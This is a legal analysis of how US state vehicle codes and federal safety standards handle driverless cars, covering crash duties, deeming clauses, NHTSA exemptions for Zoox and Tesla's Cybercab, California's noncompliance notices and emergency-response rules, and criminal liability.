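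Florida's texting exemption shows how an old amendment can interfere with a new definition. It excuses an operator who is "operating an autonomous vehicle" with the system engaged. Since 2019, however, the engaged system has itself been the operator, so the person sending messages should not need an exemption. Because courts generally try to give every clause some effect, a lawyer could argue that the legislature kept the exemption because the person is still an operator for some purposes. Smith, writing on Robohub in 2016, similarly inferred from a telephone exemption in Michigan's bills that passengers might count as operators, since otherwise they would not need it. Florida's drafters could have avoided the doubt by deleting the exemption when they changed the definition.

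### Arizona and Texas keep the crash duties

Arizona also amended its crash provisions section by section, but it replaced duties instead of lifting them. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the 2021 bill, *HB 2813*, a fully autonomous vehicle that injures someone while operating without a human driver must stop and stay at the scene until it or its owner has contacted the police and the injured person has received the owner's name, address and registration number. Arizona requires both steps, whereas Florida's two conditions are alternatives. If the vehicle hits an unattended car, the vehicle's owner must find the car's owner or leave a written notice in an obvious place, which means sending somebody there.

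The Arizona amendments, as the summary lists them, provide no substitute for the duty to give reasonable assistance. An injured person in Arizona learns whom to claim against but may have no better right to roadside help than one in Florida.

The Texas Legislature kept all the crash duties with one sentence. After a collision, the automated vehicle, "a person on behalf of the automated motor vehicle" or any human driver must comply with chapter 550, which covers collisions. The drafters did not have to decide which duties a machine could perform, so they could not drop one by mistake. A company can comply by having its staff do whatever the car cannot.

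The clause lists three possible performers, joined by "or", without specifying which is at fault if nobody acts. A vehicle cannot pay a fine, and no particular person is bound to act on its behalf. The act's citation clause, which sends tickets to the owner or the authorization holder, fills most of this gap for minor violations. Commercial operators of driverless vehicles must also give the state a plan for how emergency crews can reach a support specialist while the vehicle is running. Private owners do not have to provide one, so crews may be unable to reach the person responsible for a family car.

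Texas can still lift individual duties later. Its Public Safety Commission may exempt automated vehicles from a specific traffic law by rule if it determines that this will not put public safety at risk. This is clause-by-clause amendment by an agency, and reversing it does not require a new statute.

### Treating the physical act as done

Michigan enacted the catch-all clause that Smith had criticised when it was a bill. The *Michigan Vehicle Code* still treats an engaged system as "deemed to satisfy electronically all physical acts" required of a driver, and Arizona has enacted the same wording. Such a clause is a quick way to deal with rules like New York's one-hand requirement.

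Smith thought the provision's drafters may have meant that a system which achieves the same end as a human driver does not break the law merely by using different means. But Smith thought the most natural reading of the wording is that the system satisfies every requirement of physical action, even if it achieves nothing equivalent.

A judge who preferred the narrower meaning could rely on the word "electronically". The clause would then cover signalling a turn or applying the brakes, which a system can do by sending a command, but not carrying an injured person, which it cannot do that way. A defendant would point to "all" and to "deemed", a word legislators use to treat something as true when it is not.

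The choice of reading makes little difference to a rule about holding the steering wheel, since the car is under control either way, but it matters a great deal after a crash. The duty to give a name might still apply even under the broad reading, because giving a name may not be a physical act. Lifting or carrying someone, the duty the machine is least able to perform, is plainly a physical act, so the broad reading would treat the system as having satisfied that duty while the person was still lying in the road.

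Arizona's crash amendments limit the damage done by its deeming clause. Courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one, so the duty to pass on the owner's details should apply despite that clause. The summary shows no specific replacement for the duty to give reasonable assistance, so the clause is more likely to override it.

The Michigan Legislature extended the clause to "any remote or expert-controlled assist activity" for driverless fleets run by vehicle manufacturers. A manufacturer could argue that a remote worker who had only looked at a screen had performed every physical act required after a crash.

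A small change in wording would remove the fiction. Under a provision reproduced in PocketLaw's *Licensing*, the system "shall satisfy electronically" the physical acts of a conventional driver. If the system fails to perform an act, that failure is a violation, and the act does not count as done. But some of these acts have no electronic form, so the legislature would need to assign them to a person.

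### Which truck rules apply only to a human?

Texas used a catch-all clause for commercial vehicles. An automated truck must follow the state's commercial-vehicle laws, except for any provision that "by its nature reasonably applies only to a human driver". The Arizona Legislature's *Commercial motor vehicles* has almost the same text. The South Dakota Legislature's *Operation of commercial vehicles* (2024) omits "by its nature".

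Limits on driving hours exist because people get tired, so a court could easily hold that they do not apply to software. VTTI's *Trucking Fleet Concept of Operations for Automated Driving System-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2024) lists freedom from these limits as one of the advantages of automated trucks.

Inspections are a harder case. Suppose a commercial rule requires the driver to check the brakes, tyres and load and sign a form before setting off. The trucking company would argue that software cannot walk around a truck or sign anything, so the rule is by its nature for humans. The state would reply that the rule exists to keep trucks with bad brakes off the road, and that bad brakes are just as dangerous when nobody is in the cab.

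The state probably has the better argument, because the exception covers only rules that apply solely to a human *driver*, and a mechanic at the depot can inspect the truck without driving it. The clause also begins by requiring compliance, and a court may be reluctant to let the exception defeat a safety rule whose purpose still holds. But if the company faced a penalty, it could ask the court to resolve any doubt in its favour.

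If the state wins, the rule still requires "the driver" to make the inspection, and the court has to infer that the company must send a mechanic. If the company wins, the whole inspection duty disappears, because the catch-all cannot remove the signature requirement without also removing the brake check. The missing words in South Dakota might help a company slightly, because a judge could consider whether the rule is practical for an empty cab as well as what kind of rule it is.

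State catch-alls also cannot set aside federal truck-safety regulations. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a federal research body, reviewed those regulations and expected trucks with no human aboard to have the more serious compliance problems, depending on how officials interpreted the key terms. A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would require the Secretary of Transportation to amend the regulations by 30 September 2027 to clarify that rules which "reasonably apply only to a human driver" do not apply to driving systems. The bill uses almost the same test as Texas, but an agency would apply it to each rule in advance. A trucking company would then know, before any crash or lawsuit, whether it had to inspect the brakes.

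### The 2018 audit and what states did with it

The National Academies audit had flagged most of these duties before Florida acted. The National Cooperative Highway Research Program's *Developing the Autonomous Vehicle Action Plan* explains how the auditors chose their fifteen states. Five had elaborate laws on automated driving by November 2016, five had tests on their roads but little legislation, and five had done almost nothing. The auditors also reviewed the 2000 edition of the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that a number of states had used as a starting point.

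The auditors read each code from front to back with a list of trigger questions, including whether the operator must be human or awake, whether the operator must see the road through the windshield, and whether there are penalties for leaving children in an unattended vehicle. (The 2019 Uniform Act has its own rule on children left alone.) They chose to flag too many provisions rather than too few, sorted them into categories, and showed the preliminary findings to regulators, Texas legislators and academics. Virginia's motor vehicle department reviewed the entire draft in about a month.

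The team condensed its findings into a checklist of 23 recommendations, ranked largely by when the technology would make each one pressing. The National Academies volume on priorities puts unattended vehicles in 2018–2020 because robotaxi companies expected to start soon and their empty cars might count as unattended. It leaves distraction rules and crash aid until 2021–2025. The team noted that giving aid "requires a human" and advised states to amend the aid statutes accordingly, but did not specify who should help instead.

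A ranking by possible harm would have put crash aid ahead of parking, because a missing aid duty can leave an injured person without help, while an outdated parking rule delays a taxi business. The actual ranking also affected the advice on uniformity. The auditors wanted common wording for unattended vehicles but saw no particular reason for it in crash aid.

Florida changed both sets of rules in 2019, ahead of the suggested schedule for crash aid, and Arizona replaced its crash duties in 2021. Several states also followed the advice to clarify who the operator is, using deeming clauses. Michigan's clause on physical acts and the screen exemptions in Florida and Virginia were not responses to the report because they came before it.

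A state that did what the auditors recommended may not have done so because of the audit. The Florida Senate analysts cited federal guidance that urged states to review traffic laws that might be barriers to automated vehicles. The auditors had started with the same narrow question of whether a law is a barrier, which leads a drafter to remove a duty without asking who relied on it. Counting the states that have since changed their crash-aid laws would require reading the vehicle codes again, because the IIHS table of automated-vehicle laws does not attempt to cover general vehicle codes.

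## Equipment rules written for a human at the controls

Florida lifted its ban on video screens by amending a state statute, but no state can waive the federal rule that a car must have a brake pedal. That rule is part of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes for new vehicles. Until NHTSA amends the rule, a taxi without pedals must stay off the road unless its maker obtains an exemption or decides for itself that the rule does not apply.

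### What the standards assume

Each standard deals with one part of the vehicle, such as its brakes, lamps or mirrors. Some set a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, while others specify a device and assume somebody is there to use it. The brake standard does both. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), it requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA (2026) describes the standards on windscreen wipers and defrosters as "premised on the assumption that a person needs an unobstructed view". Yet no standard requires an accelerator pedal, even though a human driver needs one, as NHTSA confirmed to the trade press in Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

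Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the applicable standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, so the manufacturer makes the first decision about which standards apply.

A manufacturer that knows its vehicle does not comply with an equipment rule can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption on one of several statutory grounds. One ground, described by the suppliers' association MEMA (2026), is that the exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature. Another is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA asks for public comment before it decides, and it can attach conditions to the exemption.

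### From the Google letter to the brake pedal

In November 2015 Google's self-driving car project asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to leave the controls out partly because it feared passengers who grabbed them would make the car less safe. NHTSA's chief counsel replied in February 2016 that for this design the agency would read "driver" to mean the self-driving system, not any of the occupants.

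The letter worked like a deeming clause, with the same limits. It helped with standards that only mention a driver, but the brake standard still called for a foot control, so NHTSA told Google that it would need an amendment or an exemption. The new reading also left the agency without a way to test compliance. An inspector can sit in the driver's seat to check that a required display is visible, but NHTSA had no procedure for checking that software had received the same information.

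NHTSA then began amending its rules. It asked the public about barriers to vehicles without controls in February 2018 and finished the first part of the amendments, on crash protection, in March 2022. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA* (2022) quotes the agency as calling manual controls "logically unnecessary" in vehicles that only an ADS would drive. The crash rules had treated the left front seat as the driver's, so removing the steering wheel raised the question of how to protect a passenger sitting there. NHTSA required that seat to be as safe as the right front seat, and Carrier Management (2022) reports that the cost of doing so would partly offset the savings from omitting the controls. The crash-protection rules did not apply to vehicles built to carry no occupants.

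The 2022 rule also defined "manually operated driving controls" as controls that an occupant can use to steer the vehicle or manage its speed in real time. The 2026 proposals depend on that definition. In March, NHTSA proposed to exempt vehicles without these controls from the wiper and defroster standards and from the requirement to display the selected gear. A vehicle that has these controls must still meet every standard, even if its driving system never hands control to a person.

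Wipers keep the view clear for a human driver. An automated driving system has a similar need, because mud can block its sensors. In the same proposal, NHTSA warned that a manufacturer's failure to keep sensors clear could be a safety defect. That protection is weaker than a standard, because every vehicle must pass a standard's test before sale, while the agency has to find a defect before it can act, usually after something has gone wrong.

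The brake proposal followed in June 2026, more than ten years after the letter to Google. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* explains that vehicles designed never to have a human driver could omit the pedal but would have to stop within the same distances, tested under alternative procedures. This is roughly the change Bennett Moses discussed, from requiring a device to requiring a result, and it keeps the purpose of the old rule.

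The brake tests establish that the car can stop when commanded, but they do not examine whether the software gives the command in time. When humans drove, federal standards covered the brakes and state licensing covered the driver. Florida and several other states have dropped the licence requirement for driverless cars, and Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted in June that NHTSA had not yet proposed any performance standard for driving systems.

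By the end of July the agency had also proposed changing the rules on tyre placards and announced that it would revise those on dashboard controls, lamps, mirrors, stability control and sun visors. A lighting proposal came in October. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes optional cyan lamps that would come on only when nobody is expected to watch the road. They could help with the National Academies auditors' worry that a police officer cannot tell whether a system is engaged. But because the lamps are optional, an officer could not infer from their absence that a human was driving.

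### Zoox asks for an exemption and Tesla does not

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, first tried to operate without an exemption. In July 2022 it certified that its vehicle, which has two rows of inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals, met all the standards. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 (Korosec, *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*, 2025). The agency's December 2024 inspection report listed several apparent violations (Stocktwits, *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*, 2025). In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads, but not charge for rides.

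According to PolicyRisk's summary of the application, Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 for permission to run a commercial service. NHTSA (2026) granted the vehicle an exemption from parts of eight standards, effective 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency found that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year.

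The conditions cover much more than the missing equipment. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that it can update and expand as Zoox's driving system matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and it may not sell the vehicles to the public (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Roy that the vehicle's systems exceeded the performance the standards require, but the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

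On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and told NHTSA that it had certified the car as compliant, the route that Zoox had abandoned. The agency opened an audit the same day. In the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and asks how far the certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. An exemption would have limited production, and Tesla's plans depend on building millions of Cybercabs, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out.

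If Tesla did decide that the pedal rule cannot apply to a car without a driver, it relied on a catch-all clause that NHTSA never wrote. The agency's past conduct counts against that reading. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that the pedal rule needed changing, and it later found fault with Zoox's certification. It has also proposed removing the pedal requirement, which would be pointless if the requirement did not already apply to these cars. Tesla may have a better argument, such as a different way of meeting the standards, but outsiders cannot assess it. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company had to answer 21 questions under oath, with $139 million at stake. Tesla answered them, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains no information at all.

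Zoox now has a production cap, reporting duties and a ban on public sales. Tesla's certification imposes none of these. In October, Tesla was aiming to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Unless the audit goes against Tesla, other manufacturers will have little reason to apply for exemptions. The result also matters in Utah, where the definition of an ADS now depends on the federal standards.

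### Warning triangles behind a driverless truck

Federal truck rules contain a similar obstacle, but it is an action the driver must take rather than a part the truck must have. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for reasons other than traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard lamps and, within ten minutes, set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, these go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. Software can switch on the lamps but cannot set out the devices.

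In January 2023, Waymo and the truck-automation company Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for a five-year exemption. They proposed flashing beacons on the truck's cab, which start at once and don't require anyone to walk beside fast traffic to place them. The agency refused in December 2024, although the statute gives it 180 days to decide. It found that the companies had not shown an equal level of safety, and it objected that the request was too broad because it would also have covered other operators of Level 4 trucks.

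Aurora challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court in January 2025. In October the agency gave the company a three-month waiver to use the beacons. By then the companies had waited 33 months. This kind of waiver does not require public comment, so it received less outside scrutiny than the refusal had.

Beacons serve much of the rule's purpose of warning approaching drivers early, but they are less effective when a truck stops just past a bend or the crest of a hill. The old rule makes the driver put a triangle 100 to 500 feet back in those places, so that traffic sees the triangle before the truck. A beacon fixed to the cab is hidden along with the truck. The agency could have addressed this without requiring triangles everywhere, by requiring either a following vehicle or a remote worker who sends someone to such stops.

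### One hand on the wheel in New York

New York's one-hand rule has no exemption procedure like the federal one, so companies needed the legislature to act. In 2017, five years after Smith singled the rule out, legislators allowed the motor vehicle commissioner to approve tests of automated vehicles despite the rule. A licensed person had to be in the car and ready to take control, and the state police supervised the tests. The permission was temporary, and the legislature has renewed it several times.

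Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February. New York's rule that drivers keep a hand on the wheel therefore remained in place for everything except approved tests. The rule serves no purpose in an empty car, but it is still useful in a Level 2 car, whose human driver must be ready to steer. Repealing it would remove that protection, while an exception for engaged Level 4 systems would keep it. The 2019 Uniform Act's general exemption from equipment rules would not clearly settle the matter, because New York's rule governs the driver's hands and not the car's equipment.

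### Delay as a cost and delay as a review

The clock in the table starts when a company, NHTSA or, in New York's case, a scholar first raised the problem.

| Rule | First raised | Relief and time taken | Safety condition | Purpose kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "driver" | November 2015 | Letter, 3 months | None | Only where software can do what the standard requires |
| Crash protection | February 2018 | Final rule, 4 years | Left front seat as safe as the right | Yes |
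| Wipers and defrosters | February 2018 | Proposal only, after 8 years | Makers answer for blocked sensors under defect law | No driver's view to protect; no standard for the sensors' view |
| Brake pedal | November 2015 | Proposal only, after more than 10 years | Same stopping distances | Yes |
| Zoox's eight standards | August 2025 | Exemption, 11 months | Cap, reports, authorizations, no public sales | Yes, on NHTSA's finding of equal safety |
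| Cybercab | No exemption sought | None; audit opened September 2026 | None | Not publicly known |
| Warning triangles | January 2023 | Three-month waiver, 33 months | Flashing beacons on the cab | Mostly, but not past bends and hills |
| One hand on the wheel | 2012 | Tests only, 5 years | Licensed human ready to take over | Yes, during tests |

Supporters of faster relief say delays keep safer vehicles off the road. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed Zoox's application on these grounds, and *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* (Crenshaw, 2026) pointed to the vehicle's new safety features. Transport Topics (2026) reports that General Motors ended work on the Origin, its robotaxi without manual controls, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty. But the company's robotaxi unit had lost its California permits the year before, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, which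 weakens the Origin as evidence for faster relief.

The equipment rules did not stop automated driving. Waymo built its taxi business with cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals, so any lives saved by better driving did not depend on an exemption. The delay mainly postponed the benefits of designing a vehicle around its passengers. Those benefits may include some safety, if Google was right about passengers who grab the wheel, but probably much less than better driving provides. The triangle rule is a greater obstacle to automated driving because it can keep a person in the cab of a truck that does not otherwise need one.

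Delay can be defended because it forced a review that no other federal rule required. Zoox's vehicle had no brake pedal, so the company needed authorization from NHTSA, which could then demand reports on the vehicle's driving and control where and how Zoox expanded. A company that installs the same software in a car with a pedal needs no such authorization, even though an unused pedal does not improve the software's driving. The old rule therefore produced a useful review for a poor reason, since it selected vehicles by their controls rather than their risk.

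NHTSA expects that once it has amended the standards, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". The review would then end too. The agency is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving, and it can still order recalls. If it finishes the pedal rule before those standards, the next vehicle like Zoox's could go on sale before anyone in the federal government has examined how it drives.

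## Tickets, criminal charges and damages when no human is driving

Police officers are usually the first officials to see a driverless car break a rule. To act on the violation, an officer has to stop the car, find somebody to accuse and deliver a document to them, and then a court or agency has to impose a sanction. Stopping the car is the easy part because driving software already pulls over for patrol cars. The later steps assume a human driver, and states have adapted them in different ways.

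### An illegal U-turn in San Bruno

In September 2025, a Waymo taxi with no one in the driver's seat made an illegal U-turn in front of police running a drunk-driving operation in San Bruno, California. The taxi pulled over at once. The police department wrote afterwards that its citation books had no box for "robot". *No box for robot* (Mixon, 2026) takes its title and starting point from that remark.

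State law requires officers to issue moving violations to a driver or operator, according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*. ArcaMax instead attributes the limit to how officials had interpreted the law. The difference matters because California's 2012 act on autonomous vehicles defined the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat as the person who caused its technology to engage. A corporation can be a person under the vehicle code, so the officers had at least an argument that Waymo was the operator. But a moving-violation ticket ordinarily requires the accused to sign a promise to appear in court, and nobody in the car could sign for Waymo, so the ban on the U-turn went unenforced.

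Parking tickets avoid the problem because an officer can leave one on the windscreen without knowing who parked. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* counts 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The daily rate rose from about 11 to more than 20, and the fines totalled nearly $1 million, or roughly $120 a ticket. Waymo's service also grew, so the figures do not show that each car parked worse, but they give no sign that the fines had much effect. Delivering a ticket can still be difficult when a car has no driver to take it off the windscreen. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a Waymo driving around the city in November with a parking ticket still stuck to the glass.

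### What AB 1777 changed

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break the vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance while its system is engaged may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice must identify the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's number plate, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*.

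*Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, explains how officers deliver the notice to the manufacturer. At a traffic stop, the officer can tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it where the car's registration papers are kept or hand it to an employee who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer delivers it to an address the manufacturer has given in advance.

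The manufacturer must then pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving appeared to endanger somebody. The statute counts the 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice, but the DMV counts from when the manufacturer receives it. The DMV's version should stand, because the statute lets the department set a different timeframe. That version gives the company more time when an officer leaves a notice in an empty car and nobody finds it until the car is back at its depot.

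The notice carries no fine. A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what remedy, if any, to require. The notice has force because the department controls the manufacturer's permit. According to *SB 1246* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a later bill, the department's 2018 rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. Rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 added smaller measures, so the department can now also reduce a fleet, shorten its hours, keep it off certain kinds of road or out of certain weather, or require a human in the car.

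This arrangement covers a case that Texas missed. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle includes Level 3, so if a Level 3 car speeds with its automated driving system on, the officer can send the manufacturer a notice even though a human is in the driver's seat.

The system also relies on the company that allegedly broke the law to report the notice to the DMV, which may not learn of a missing one unless it checks with the police. A company can lose its permit for withholding a notice, which is a strong reason to comply, but only if someone detects the omission. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The section does not require the DMV to publish the number of notices, so outsiders cannot easily judge how often police use them or what happens next.

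### Citations to a company in Texas and Arizona

Under Texas's 2025 act, an officer who saw the San Bruno U-turn would write an ordinary citation to the company that holds the state authorization. In Arizona, the citation would go to whoever filed the written statement accepting penalties. Either company could pay the fine or dispute it in court, as a human driver could. California's notice involves no court and no finding that anybody broke the law.

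A citation is fairer to the company in one respect, because a judge decides whether the violation happened, and it gives the public a definite result. But a fine big enough to matter to a human driver hardly matters to a large company. A human who makes the same illegal turn every week also risks losing their licence. A fleet company has no such licence, so the state needs another way to penalize repeat violations more heavily. Texas can restrict or suspend the company's authorization, but the citation clause does not make this automatic.

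Tickets can still provide useful information. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) reports a concentration that would be odd among 83 human drivers but is natural for cars running the same software. If one car keeps making a mistake, the others probably will too, so correcting the software could prevent most of the tickets at once. An enforcement system that treats each violation as a separate driver's act misses this shared cause. California's notices at least bring the violations together at one agency.

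### Waymo in the construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 partly tests these tools. The company had introduced freeway rides the previous November. On 20 April its safety committee began reviewing one event from 11 April and five from 19 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Cars had driven onto closed on-ramps or into closed lanes, sometimes at speed. According to the recall notice, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or may not have recognised the construction zone.

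On 12 June, Waymo reported a recall to the federal regulator because its software could let vehicles enter and drive in freeway construction zones. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. The recall required a software change, and Waymo kept the affected cars off highways until it had an update ready.

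On 17 November, after the recall, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo connected the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The company then stopped freeway driving across the country, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

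Restricting the permit had the widest immediate effect. The order came from one state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but it also ended freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where that DMV has no authority. The April rules had made such a limited restriction possible. Seven months earlier, the DMV could only have suspended the permit, revoked it or done nothing.

The recall changed Waymo's behaviour too, by keeping its cars off highways for a time and committing the company to a repair. It may even have fixed the original fault, because the encounters on Highway 101 could have had another cause. However, the recall was voluntary, and Waymo had started its own review before any regulator ordered it to act. Accounts of the November order attribute it to the construction-zone incidents themselves, so it is unclear whether any police notice contributed.

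Waymo had also recalled its cars in December 2025 over their behaviour around stopped school buses, and in May 2026 after some drove onto flooded roads. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as the company's sixth. When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, the ticket penalises only that driver. A recall is meant to fix every car with the same fault, but it takes weeks and depends on a correct diagnosis. The permit order was quicker because the DMV could keep the cars off the freeway without knowing why they had entered the construction zones.

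### Cars that block fire engines and ambulances

A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can do more harm than one that makes an illegal turn. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to stop 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, refers to about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but the Assembly committee's figure of 1,593 counts stops, and one car can stop several times.

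The senator's office also describes a car stranded beside a grass fire near Redwood City in August 2025, which a highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into and move. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymos in Austin blocked police and emergency crews heading to a shooting. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since urged developers to find fixes, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

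Vehicle codes ordinarily require drivers to give way and to obey an officer's directions, which assumes a driver who can hear the officer. California's AB 1777 replaced that assumption with duties that a company can perform. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, fit each car with a voice link to a remote operator, and order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a message from officials. If a car enters such an area, the DMV may restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

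Legislators decided that this was not enough, and the governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. It will take effect on 1 July 2028. Under GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a manufacturer must immediately send a technician when a car crashes and becomes a hazard, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a car has no steering wheel or pedals, like Zoox's, the company's remote staff must be able to shut it down, drive it where officials direct, or put it in neutral so that officials can push it.

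The act also lets a city or county sue for up to $5,000 each time a manufacturer breaks the rule on technicians, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. If a hundred cars did this during one blackout, the company could owe $1 million, about as much as Waymo's San Francisco parking fines over a year and a half. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was an isolated event, and may consider causes beyond the company's control.

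An earlier, stricter version of the bill, as the committee described it in June, would have made a company owe $1,000 for a drivable car that blocked a lane for more than five minutes. The committee thought some of the bill's time limits were unrealistic in city traffic, and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted the legislature to wait until the July rules had been in force for a while. The final act leaves it to the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable response times.

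The 30-minute period starts with a request, and a company could argue that no request exists until somebody hears it. On that reading, the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold in December without speaking to anybody had not yet made a request, and companies would benefit from leaving calls unanswered. A court would probably reject that argument, since the act lets officials make the request by using the emergency line and separately requires the company to staff it. The drafters could have removed the doubt by starting the period when the official places the call. Otherwise the act is unusually clear for a rule about machines. It names the manufacturer, requires acts that the manufacturer's staff can perform, and sets a penalty that a company can pay, so a court does not have to decide who was driving.

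### Offences that need a mind or a body

States can hold a company responsible for most traffic violations without losing much, because these offences do not depend on what the driver was thinking. Mixon, a lawyer at the California Court of Appeal, points out that homicide is different because, above the level of criminal negligence, California's homicide laws require a particular mental state in a particular defendant. Restricting a company's permit may stop a dangerous fleet, but it does not convict anyone of homicide.

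Software cannot drink, so the offence of drunk driving matters only if the law treats some human as the driver. In a state where whoever starts the trip is the operator, a passenger who takes a robotaxi home after drinking may be guilty, even though the offence was meant to encourage that choice. Naming the system as the operator instead would leave little gap in drunk-driving law, because alcohol does not impair software.

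The exception is a remote driver. Someone who steers a car from a desk after drinking is as dangerous as a drunk driver behind the wheel. If the offence covers anyone who drives or controls a vehicle, a court could fairly easily apply it to a remote driver. An offence that requires the person to be in the vehicle would not cover them.

So far, prosecutors have had a human in the car to charge. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In June 2026 a Tesla in Harris County, Texas, ran off the road and hit a house, killing the woman who lived there. The arrest affidavit put its speed at 73 miles an hour on a residential street and alleged that the driver had been overriding the system with the accelerator. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and the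 case was still pending when Mixon wrote in August.

The Texas case shows how product design can make a mental state harder to prove. Investigators found searches on the driver's phone about whether Tesla's system was aggressive enough, which prosecutors may use to show that he wanted dangerous driving. But Tesla sells speed profiles that run from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", so a defendant can reply that he chose an option the manufacturer had designed and offered. That reply is weak for someone who was pressing the accelerator himself, but would be stronger for a passenger who selected a profile and then left the driving to the car.

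### Who could face charges after a fatal driverless crash

If nobody was at the controls, a prosecutor would have to look for carelessness or knowledge somewhere behind the car.

| Possible defendant | Conduct that might support a charge | Main difficulty for the prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Interfering with the car or ignoring a clear warning | Choosing a destination is not driving |
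| Private owner | Sending out a car with a sensor or brake known to be faulty | Showing that the owner understood the danger |
| Remote driver | Steering or braking with gross carelessness | A delay in the connection may have caused the crash |
| Remote assistant | Giving the car advice that was obviously dangerous | The software decided how to act on the advice |
| Engineer or manager | Keeping software in use despite knowing of a specific danger | Many people share the decision, and each knows part of the facts |
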